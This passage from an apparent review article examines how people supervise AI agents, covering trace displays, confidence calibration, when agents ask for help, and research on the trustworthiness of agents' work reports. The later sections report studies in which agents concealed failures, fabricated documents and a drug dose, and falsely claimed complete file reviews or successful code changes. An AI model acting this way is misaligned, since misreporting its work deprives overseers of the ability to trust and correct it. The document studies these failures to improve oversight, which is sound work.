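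The full log contains this information too, but it can be too long to use. The 7,230-word log about presidents' birthplaces, from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), ended in a wrong answer. Anyone checking the agents' work would have had to find the mistake in a text the length of a research paper. On a question about a baseball player, the same agents produced 71 messages totalling 6,368 words and again gave a wrong answer.

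Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers, who typically saved all the messages in one text file and read it afterwards to find out what had gone wrong. The researchers then built a tool that lets a developer return to an earlier message, edit it and rerun the agents from that point. This would help a supervisor who has found the faulty step, but finding it is still the hard part. Rerunning the agents also could not recall a payment the bank had already sent.

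### A clearer display that raised confidence more than accuracy

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make errors easier to find. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its normal display, or trace, lists the plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

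In the first study, participants set tasks for the agent and supervised it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

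Another participant used the agent to order food. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed this, although the browser showed only two. Progress messages, like final reports, can be wrong.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays of finished tasks. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a written summary with links to evidence. The third was a checklist of the answer's requirements, followed by the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the summary and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

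People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart, which makes the general approach easy to follow, did worst. An agent can take a sensible approach but still misread a price.

In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the normal one. Each participant used each display to judge four finished answers, two right and two wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

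| Measure | Normal display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Over-reliance was therefore 46 per cent with both displays. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display only because people rejected two fewer right answers. They caught errors faster but did not catch more of them. They also felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted, though the size of this increase is very uncertain because there were only 11 such cases for each display.

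The checklist's green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly treated as met still received a tick. Participants could also repeat the task in a browser, and many did, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. Participants also judged completed work, whereas a supervisor watching a live agent would have less time.

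### Selective display

More transparency does not reliably improve supervision. It helped students who could compare an agent's reasons with a commander's intent, but RoboLeader's extra detail cancelled the benefit of giving a reason, and the clearer trace did not make half-hidden errors easier to catch. Passi and Singh argue for transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive". The designer first identifies a failure the supervisor must recognise, then displays the cue that reveals it while there is still time to act. Many existing displays are built around what is easy to show. A scrolling list of tool calls, for instance, does little to help anyone notice that the agent has retained a false result from one of them.

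The biology laboratory's fly-movement plots are an example of such cues. The lead researcher checked that the traces of the left and right legs alternated, and used a second graph to see how the agent had decided whether a leg was on the ground or swinging.

The agent first had to turn the leg's position in each video frame into a speed and smooth the signal. It could then label the leg as swinging when the speed was above 20 and as planted when it was below. The graph showed this threshold as a dotted line and shaded the periods when the fly was walking, because leg movements mean something else when a fly is grooming. The researcher could see whether the labels followed the signal and stayed within the shaded periods, without reading the agent's code.

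He accepted that a trained classifier might label the steps equally well, but with the threshold he could see the rule on the graph. Like Mercado and colleagues' students, he could compare the display with something he already knew, in this case how a fly walks. The plots were part of the laboratory's tests, not a live monitoring product, and they could not reveal the one-frame shift.

The invoice agent could give the clerk a similarly quick check by showing four numbers beside each payment. For Brandt, these would be 48 pallets ordered, 40 delivered, 48 invoiced and 40 to be paid for. She could see where the numbers differ and think of the lorry without opening the log.

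Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants also valued the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A line such as "Youth price not found, estimated" would have drawn attention to the problem with the aquarium tickets. The clerk's equivalent would be "No second delivery note found, assumed eight pallets missing".

An agent that chooses what to display may leave out the assumption that matters most. Some participants in the third study became suspicious when the list of assumptions was very short. *AgentMonBench*, a benchmark described in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), tests whether a monitor can find important choices that the user was not shown and point to the evidence for them. These choices include assumptions the agent made because its instructions were incomplete, and cases where it departed from its instructions.

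A deployer can produce some of the cues without relying on the agent's judgement. Ordinary software can compare the four quantities, flag any change to a supplier's record and mark planned steps that have no match in the log. It cannot determine whether an assumption was sensible, so the clerk still needs access to the details. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. They also suggest detailed records for experts doing high-stakes work, and simpler summaries and automatic alerts for novices.

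Selective display can also hide failures that nobody anticipated. To look for them, the wholesaler could have someone read the complete log for a few randomly chosen invoices each month. If the reader finds that the agent changed Brandt's address and the clerk's screen never showed it, the wholesaler can add address changes to the display.

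## Stating uncertainty and asking for help

The agent's warning that one of Brandt's delivery notes might be missing is worth the clerk's attention only if such warnings appear mostly when something is wrong. An agent can also give the probability that its work is correct, or stop and ask her. All three depend on how well the agent estimates its own chance of error, and researchers have found these estimates to be poor for agent tasks.

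### How to measure stated confidence

An agent's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the documents to which it assigns 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should be correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator groups cases by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

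ECE = sum over all groups of (cases in the group ÷ all cases) × |stated confidence − share right|

A calibrated agent can still fail to show its supervisor where the errors are. If the invoice agent gets 980 of 1,000 documents right and states 98 per cent confidence for each, its ECE is zero, but the clerk can't tell which 20 to correct. She also needs discrimination, which means higher confidence on right cases than on wrong ones. The area under the curve (AUC, also AUROC) measures this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right case has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

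Suppose again that 40 of the 1,000 documents are foreign credit notes, which contain 18 of the 20 errors. The agent might state its confidence in any of these ways.

| Stated confidence | Credit notes (22 of 40 right) | Other documents (958 of 960 right) | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everything | 98% | 98% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Accurate for each type | 55% | 99.8% | 0 | 0.94 |
| Too high for credit notes | 90% | 99.8% | 0.014 | 0.94 |

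In the last row, the agent overstates its reliability on credit notes by 35 percentage points. The ECE is still tiny because credit notes are only 4 per cent of the documents, and the AUC hasn't changed because the documents are ranked in the same order. A deployer should therefore measure calibration separately for the types of case where errors are frequent or expensive.

Even on single questions, language models are only moderately good at distinguishing their correct answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUC values for factual questions and finds that most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, a model that gets 25 per cent of answers wrong has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5 per cent. At least three in five of the withheld answers would therefore have been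 right. An invoice agent with a similar ability to spot its own errors would mostly interrupt the clerk about documents it had read correctly.

### What models know about their own chance of success

An agent's task takes many steps, any of which can go wrong, so forecasting the outcome is harder than judging one answer. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt the same 100 programming tasks. For each attempt, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, during it, and after reading the finished code change. The estimating agent could read the code but not run the tests.

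| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast after the work | AUC of forecasts before the work | AUC of forecasts after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The average forecasts were all far too high, and individual forecasts were only slightly better than guesses at separating successes from failures. For every model, forecasts made beforehand separated them a little better than forecasts made after seeing the finished work, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. For one task, the first forecast was a 45 per cent chance of success, because the agent might not find the exact name of a setting in a browser's code. The forecast rose to 82 per cent after the agent made a plausible-looking change, but the change failed.

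Claude's forecasts during the work would have been just as little use to a supervisor deciding whether to step in, because they fell about as far in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed. The average forecast fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, by then below Claude's actual success rate.

Telling the estimating agent to look for faults improved its calibration. In one task, the agent first gave a change to a library catalogue an 85 per cent chance of being correct. When told to look for faults, it found that the catalogue would fetch a new piece of information but never display it, and gave the change, which did fail, a 25 per cent chance. Across all tasks, the instruction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost per review.

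For GPT, however, the instruction lowered forecasts by about the same amount whether the work was right or wrong. Lowering them that way takes only simple arithmetic. When Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT's ordinary forecasts to fit its record, the ECE fell to 0.01. Similarly, if the invoice agent got only 140 of 200 documents right when it stated 90 per cent, the wholesaler's software can display 70 per cent instead. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases, so the clerk still won't know which documents to open first. The wholesaler also has to repeat the rescaling after each model update.

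Asking several models for a forecast did not produce reliable predictions. Before the work began, the three models agreed 87 per cent of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those agreed forecasts were right.

Later studies also found overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success at tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The least overconfident, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence can help rank cases but needs rescaling before being used as a probability.

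Developers may be able to train agents to forecast their own success better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small agents for stating confidence that matched the outcome. In a text-based simulation, their early forecasts became useful without lowering their success rate. The agents learned which tasks they tended to fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. An invoice agent trained this way might learn to doubt all foreign credit notes, which would help a clerk who didn't know the agent had trouble with them, but it might still be unable to pick out the ones it had misread.

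### How people read expressions of doubt

Supervisors usually see an agent's uncertainty expressed in words rather than probabilities. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such wording changes what people do. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Others saw impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but".

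| Group | Participants | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no expressions of doubt | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 114 | 58.4%, without seeing its answers | 74.2% |

First-person doubt made people agree with the AI less and answer correctly more often. The impersonal wording had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Even with first-person doubt, people did no better than those who had no AI, but the AI was right only half the time, so it was unlikely to help.

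Kim and colleagues placed the doubtful phrases at random, so the phrases carried no information about which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person doubt were right on 75.7 per cent of the questions where it appeared and 73.6 per cent of those where it did not, compared with 63.9 per cent for people who saw no doubt at all. The wording therefore seems to have made people more careful in general. But they were also less willing to use the system again, and a supervisor who reacts that way to a reliable agent will do work the agent could have done.

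The exact phrase matters too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 per cent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 per cent when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". An agent that varies its wording for style may unintentionally change how much the clerk checks. A deployer could give the agent a few fixed phrases and tie each to a range of measured error rates.

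*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's confidence with what readers inferred from its text. The model's confidence was calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users normally don't see. In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers with AUC values of about 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. The explanations therefore left out information the models had about their likely errors.

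Another 179 people read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was right. This is a reason for an agent to state its doubts briefly. If the warning about Brandt's delivery note came after three paragraphs on how the agent had matched the invoice, those paragraphs might reassure the clerk more than the warning alerted her.

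Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. When they did change the model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model. Telling the clerk that an invoice is doubtful helps her only if she can check it, for instance by phoning the warehouse.

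Accurate confidence figures may not be enough if the reader's trust is already too high or too low. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors diagnoses from a simulated AI whose displayed confidence was calibrated by design. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the right ones, compared with 40 per cent otherwise. Showing the doctors reasons against the AI's advice when their trust was high, and reasons for it when their trust was low, reduced both kinds of mistake. However, the doctors reported their trust after every case, whereas a workplace agent would have to infer it from behaviour alone, which the researchers could not do well.

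These experiments used short tasks and older or simulated systems, and evidence from ordinary use is more limited. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 replies that people had sent to chatbots. After an answer that expressed uncertainty, people were slightly more inclined to ask for evidence than to dispute the answer outright, but this association can't show that the wording caused it. About 32 per cent of the answers people could have checked appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.3 per cent contained a written web address. An agent that expresses doubt should also give the supervisor something to check, such as the scan of the delivery note it could not read.

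### When the agent should ask

An agent that doubts its next step can continue or stop and ask. Continuing risks an error, and asking takes up the supervisor's time. If p is the chance of an error, C its cost and k the cost of an interruption, the agent should ask when

p × C > k

The left side is the average loss from continuing. The rule assumes that the person's answer always prevents the error, so k is the only loss from asking. The clerk made the same kind of comparison when deciding which documents to check, but now the agent makes it for her. Bansal and colleagues, in their review of communication with agents, describe earlier dialogue systems that similarly weighed their uncertainty about a user's goals against the benefits and drawbacks of each possible action.

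Suppose the clerk also supervises payments for the wholesaler's British branch, and a question takes £3 worth of her time.

| Chance of error | Cost of the error | Average loss from continuing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £5,000 | £100 | Asks, because £100 is more than £3 |
| 2% | £50 | £1 | Continues, because £1 is less than £3 |
| 2%, but the agent estimates 0.04% | £5,000 | £100, but the agent calculates £2 | Continues, although it should ask |

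In the last case the agent follows the rule but stays silent because its estimate is wrong. If an error costs £5,000, the agent should ask whenever p is above 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06 per cent. An agent that estimated the 2 per cent chance at 1 per cent would still ask. Moderate overconfidence therefore does little harm when errors are expensive, but near-certainty can do a great deal of harm by pushing the estimate below the threshold for asking.

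Before starting the tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro put its chance of success at 99 per cent on average, but it failed 78 per cent of them. If asking a question costs £3, an agent that assumed a 1 per cent chance of failure would ask only when an error would cost more than £300. At the true failure rate, it should ask whenever an error would cost more than about £4.

A deployer can avoid this problem by using measured error rates instead of the agent's own estimates. Dividing £3 by the error rate gives the cost above which the agent must ask. The updated invoice agent got 72 of 300 partial deliveries wrong, or 24 per cent, so it should ask about any partial delivery where an error would cost more than £12.50. For a type of document that it gets wrong once in 600 cases, the limit is £1,800. The agent could still ask about cases below these limits when it is unsure, but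 it would have to ask about every case above them, however confident it was.

The rule assumes that an answer prevents the error, which is often too optimistic. If the clerk catches only a share q of the errors she is asked about, the rule becomes q × p × C > k. With q at one half, a question in the £5,000 case saves £50 on average, which still easily justifies asking. If she approves everything without looking, q is zero and no question is worth asking. Too many questions can push her towards doing that, which makes each question less useful.

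Asking well can raise q. If the agent says only "I'm not sure about this invoice", the clerk has to find the problem herself. If it says "Brandt has billed 48 pallets and I can find delivery notes for 40. Did the other eight arrive?", she can settle it with one call to the warehouse. The agent can also lower k by carrying on with other invoices while it waits. If it holds the payment until Friday, she can answer several questions together.

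### How often agents ask, and how often people want them to

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) presents the largest set of field data on when an agent stops to ask, drawn from about 500,000 sessions with the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions as tasks grew harder.

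This suggests that the agent's questions track difficulty to some extent. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before work starts, may affect how often it asks. The data don't show what happened when the agent should have asked but did not.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
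|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
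| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People most often interrupted the agent to supply context or a correction. In some of these cases the agent probably should have asked a question, but in others it may have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying conversations.

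Users changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder work that needed more correction. The pattern may not carry over to accounts departments, because the clerk can't test a payment the way programmers can test code before releasing it.

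Surveys suggest that people want agents to ask some questions during a task, at predictable points. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 software developers, nearly all of whom used programming agents at least weekly. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through review. The sample is small and very experienced, but the result fits an earlier study of 48 people, cited in the same paper, in which 81 per cent preferred intermediate checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end.

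A milestone gives the supervisor a predictable moment to pay attention, but it can come after the harm is done. If the invoice agent checks in once it has prepared the week's payments, the clerk can still stop them, but an email the agent sent to Brandt on Tuesday has already gone out. A deployer could combine milestones for ordinary progress with the escalation rule for steps the agent can't reverse.

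Shukla and colleagues also built an agent, Hedwig, that learns from a developer's approvals and refusals when to check in. They tested it on 11 simulated changes to code, using invented decision histories. Another AI model judged that four of the changes needed a check-in with a cautious developer. Hedwig checked in on all four and asked two unnecessary questions. Claude Code, which had the developer's preferences as written instructions, asked about only two. For a permissive developer who needed no check-ins, Hedwig still asked four times and Claude Code never did.

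An agent that learns from the clerk's approvals to ask less often could learn the wrong lesson, as the invoice agent did with Carter Haulage, and she would notice only that it was asking fewer questions. Hedwig partly guards against this by letting developers inspect what it has learned and withdraw permission in one area while keeping the rest.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to disclose

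Developers also write general rules about disclosure and asking for help. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and honest about what it did and did not do in its work and about any mistakes.

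The constitution's advice on asking for help resembles the escalation rule but gives no numbers. On long tasks, waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question and keep working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of its five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The edition from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) already listed expressing uncertainty and controlling side effects among the ways to limit the harm from a model's errors.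 The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

Both companies therefore ask for honesty about uncertainty, but they describe an agent's response to unclear instructions differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The revised Spec also explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Anthropic puts more emphasis on asking, and its *Trustworthy agents* argues that an agent can do what users want only if it knows when to stop and ask. In practice the two approaches overlap, since Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid needless waiting.

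An agent handling Brandt's invoice could satisfy either document by paying for 40 pallets and stating that it had assumed the other eight were missing, or by asking about them first. The choice depends on how much a wrong payment costs the wholesaler and how much a minute of the clerk's time is worth. Neither company can know these figures, so the wholesaler has to supply them. It could write the resulting limits into the agent's instructions, but in Shukla and colleagues' test, Claude Code let through two changes that its written instructions told it to raise. A limit in the software that releases payments would apply whether or not the agent decided to ask.

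## Whether an agent's report of its work can be believed

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a report of what it did and achieved. Many supervisors read little else. A limit in the payment software holds back a large transfer regardless of what the agent writes, but most of an agent's work never reaches such a limit. For that work, the supervisor uses the report to decide whether to look any further.

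An agent writes the report of its work the same way it writes any other text, but the surrounding software records in the execution log every file the agent opens and every email it sends, whether or not the agent later mentions them.

Suppose she asks the invoice agent to compare 60 suppliers' account statements with the wholesaler's books. The agent opens 43 of the statements and finds two differences, one with a supplier called Dorn. Its report could go wrong in several ways.

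| What the agent writes | What the log contains | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked all 60 statements." | Entries for opening 43 statements | Overclaim: the agent's own record contradicts the statement. |
| "I found two differences." | The same 43 entries | Omission: the sentence is true, but the clerk will assume that the other 58 statements matched. |
| "Dorn's balance differs because its software rounds VAT." | The two balances, and no test of any cause | Unsupported explanation: it may be right, but the agent has not established it. |

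These problems can occur without any intention to deceive. They are also separate from the quality of the work. An agent can skip 17 statements and admit it, and another can falsely claim to have opened all 60 even if the ones it skipped contained no errors.

### Failures that agents concealed

An early systematic test dates from December 2025. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, borrowed the idea of "upward deception" from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. They define it with a function Φ, which is 1 if a task with goal g appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed. Upward deception occurs when

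Φ(report, g) > Φ(record, g)

A person who reads only the report would conclude that the agent succeeded, but the agent's record of actions and results shows that it failed.

The researchers gave 11 models 200 tasks and arranged for something to go wrong in each. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the agent had disclosed the problem.

| What went wrong | Average share of tasks in which the agent concealed it |
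|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file. | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer. | 76.4% |
| The agent could not open the file, but a similar one was in the same folder. | 53.6% (answered from the similar file) |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the document. | 72.0% |
| The document did not exist. | 60.7% |

When the document did not exist, agents wrote a substitute and saved it under the requested name in 45 per cent of tasks, without any hint that they had made it up. In another case, an agent looking for a dose of the blood thinner Xarelto logged "Dose found: None" but gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

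Agents are commonly told to answer in a fixed format, such as a choice between several options, and this made concealment more frequent. In tests by Guo and colleagues, three models concealed 87.5 to 95 per cent of failures to read or find the information when the format was required, and 47.5 to 72.5 per cent when it was not. Explicitly telling the models to report problems and not to guess also helped, but they still concealed 25 to 50 per cent of failures. If the invoice agent's form has only the options "pay" and "dispute", the wholesaler should therefore add "could not check".

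These were 2025 models, and the researchers had made the tasks impossible to do as instructed. The results don't show what an agent reports when it could do the whole job but skips part of it.

### Reviews that left files unread

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this with tasks the agents could finish. Their OverclaimBench has five jobs, including auditing the security of a billing service, vetting mathematical proofs and planning a software team's work. Each job came with 100 to 519 files to review. Each job's files fitted into every model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so lack of space does not explain why an agent left some unread. The researchers asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

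To find out which files an agent had read, the researchers identified lines that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as read if any of its unique lines appeared in the output of the agent's tools. This rule is lenient because a search that returned one sentence from a document counted as reading it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of unread files.

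The study covers 12 models and 1,140 runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file. | 366 | 32.1% |
| It left files unread and admitted this. | 152 | 13.3% |
| It left files unread and did not disclose this. | 213 | 18.7% |
| It left files unread and claimed a complete review. | 409 | 35.9% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs, and in 80.4 per cent of those runs the report misled the reader. The rate ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models in the same family were not reliably more honest about incomplete reviews.

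Models that misled readers at similar rates did so in different ways. Claude Fable 5 left 53 of its 100 reviews incomplete. It claimed a complete review in 39 of those 53 and did not mention the gap in one. Grok-4.6 left 82 incomplete, claimed a complete review in only 8 of them and did not mention the gap in 54. Both misled the reader in about three-quarters of their incomplete reviews, but a supervisor who looked only for false statements would find Grok far more honest.

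The researchers had also planted defects in the files, which deployers can do to test supervisors too. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4 per cent of the defects, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their readers knew about the omission. That figure is high partly because many of the admissions came from the job with mathematical proofs, where the defects were hardest to spot.

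A truthful claim to have opened every file is also weak evidence of a careful review. Of the runs that read something from every file, 17.8 per cent covered less than half of the lines. In a separate check, the researchers gave a model one faulty proof to sign off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its usual, correct form and certified that it had checked the argument line by line. A supervisor could confirm from the log that the model had opened the proof, but not that it had checked each line.

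Many agents can pass parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six of the models, requiring subagents in half of the reviews and forbidding them in the rest.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
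| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made the work more thorough, so fewer reports misled the reader overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent was even less likely to disclose it.

The researchers used large collections of files because smaller ones did not reliably produce overclaims, and they refined the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. The percentages therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. The clerk's 60 statements are a smaller job, but of the same kind.

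Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could cause overclaims. The people or programs grading an agent may see only its final message, so they can't tell whether it completed a review or only claimed to, and they may even grade it lower for admitting that it didn't finish. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did the work they reported, so training never taught them to report unfinished work. The study did not test either explanation.

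### Reports from real programming sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined work reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which software developers used coding agents on their own projects. One researcher compared 435 reports with the record of the work that preceded them, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

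"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim" here. It covers claims that the record contradicts and claims that go further than the record justifies. The researchers did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent had not tested it.

Yang and colleagues used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of claim go wrong. A developer had challenged each of these claims, and the agent had then admitted it was wrong or unsupported.

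| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent added four items to a list of six and reported that there were now 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a lack of sound, although its tests had not isolated that component. |
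| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that its fix was part of a set of changes, which the project had accepted over an hour before the fix existed. |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims belong to several categories. The real frequencies may differ because this set contains only problems that a developer noticed and the agent acknowledged.

Most of the work in these examples was real, so the false part of the report is easy to miss. The 225 tests did pass, but they could not show where the agent had sent the changes. Similarly, an invoice agent could change a supplier's payment terms from 30 days to 14 and report that Friday's payment now follows the new terms, even though the software had calculated that payment's date before the change. A clerk who checked the supplier's record would see the new terms and might conclude that the whole report was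 true.

Dealing with an unfaithful claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The median was 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the time the developer spent reading and typing, so they don't measure human effort. They also include some work the agent should already have finished, such as sending the changes to the right repository.

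Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40 per cent of their messages about these problems, compared with 18 per cent of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 31 per cent when the messages that first raised a problem were excluded. Some of this dissatisfaction was probably with software that still didn't work rather than with the agent's report.

### Why omission alone is not dishonesty

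Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, who also used SWE-chat to compare plans with logs, measured how much of the log appears in the final report. Across 5,115 sessions, reports mentioned an average of 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions.

Agents did not necessarily hide the other ten, since a report that mentioned every action would only duplicate the log. A typical session contained 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a report of that length could refer to no more than 7 per cent of the actions, even if every claim was true.

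An omission misleads when the missing fact would change what the reader does next. The clerk doesn't need to know that the agent searched the supplier folder 12 times, but she would open the 17 unread statements herself if she knew about them. The share of actions a report leaves out can't distinguish harmless omissions from misleading ones. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, that share was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

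The low share does mean that a report is a poor guide to how the agent worked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the reports and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in each log. The model averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the log. This is partly a result of how they measured it, because if the agent carried out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, and the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. The finding still gives the clerk reason to be careful when a report follows the original plan step by step, because it may describe what the agent intended to do rather than what it did.

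### How far the studies agree

Yang and colleagues drew on the same collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so their results do not independently confirm each other. In that collection, 83 per cent of sessions came from one product, Claude Code, and all came from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Agents' reports on other work, such as handling invoices or job applicants, may be better or worse.

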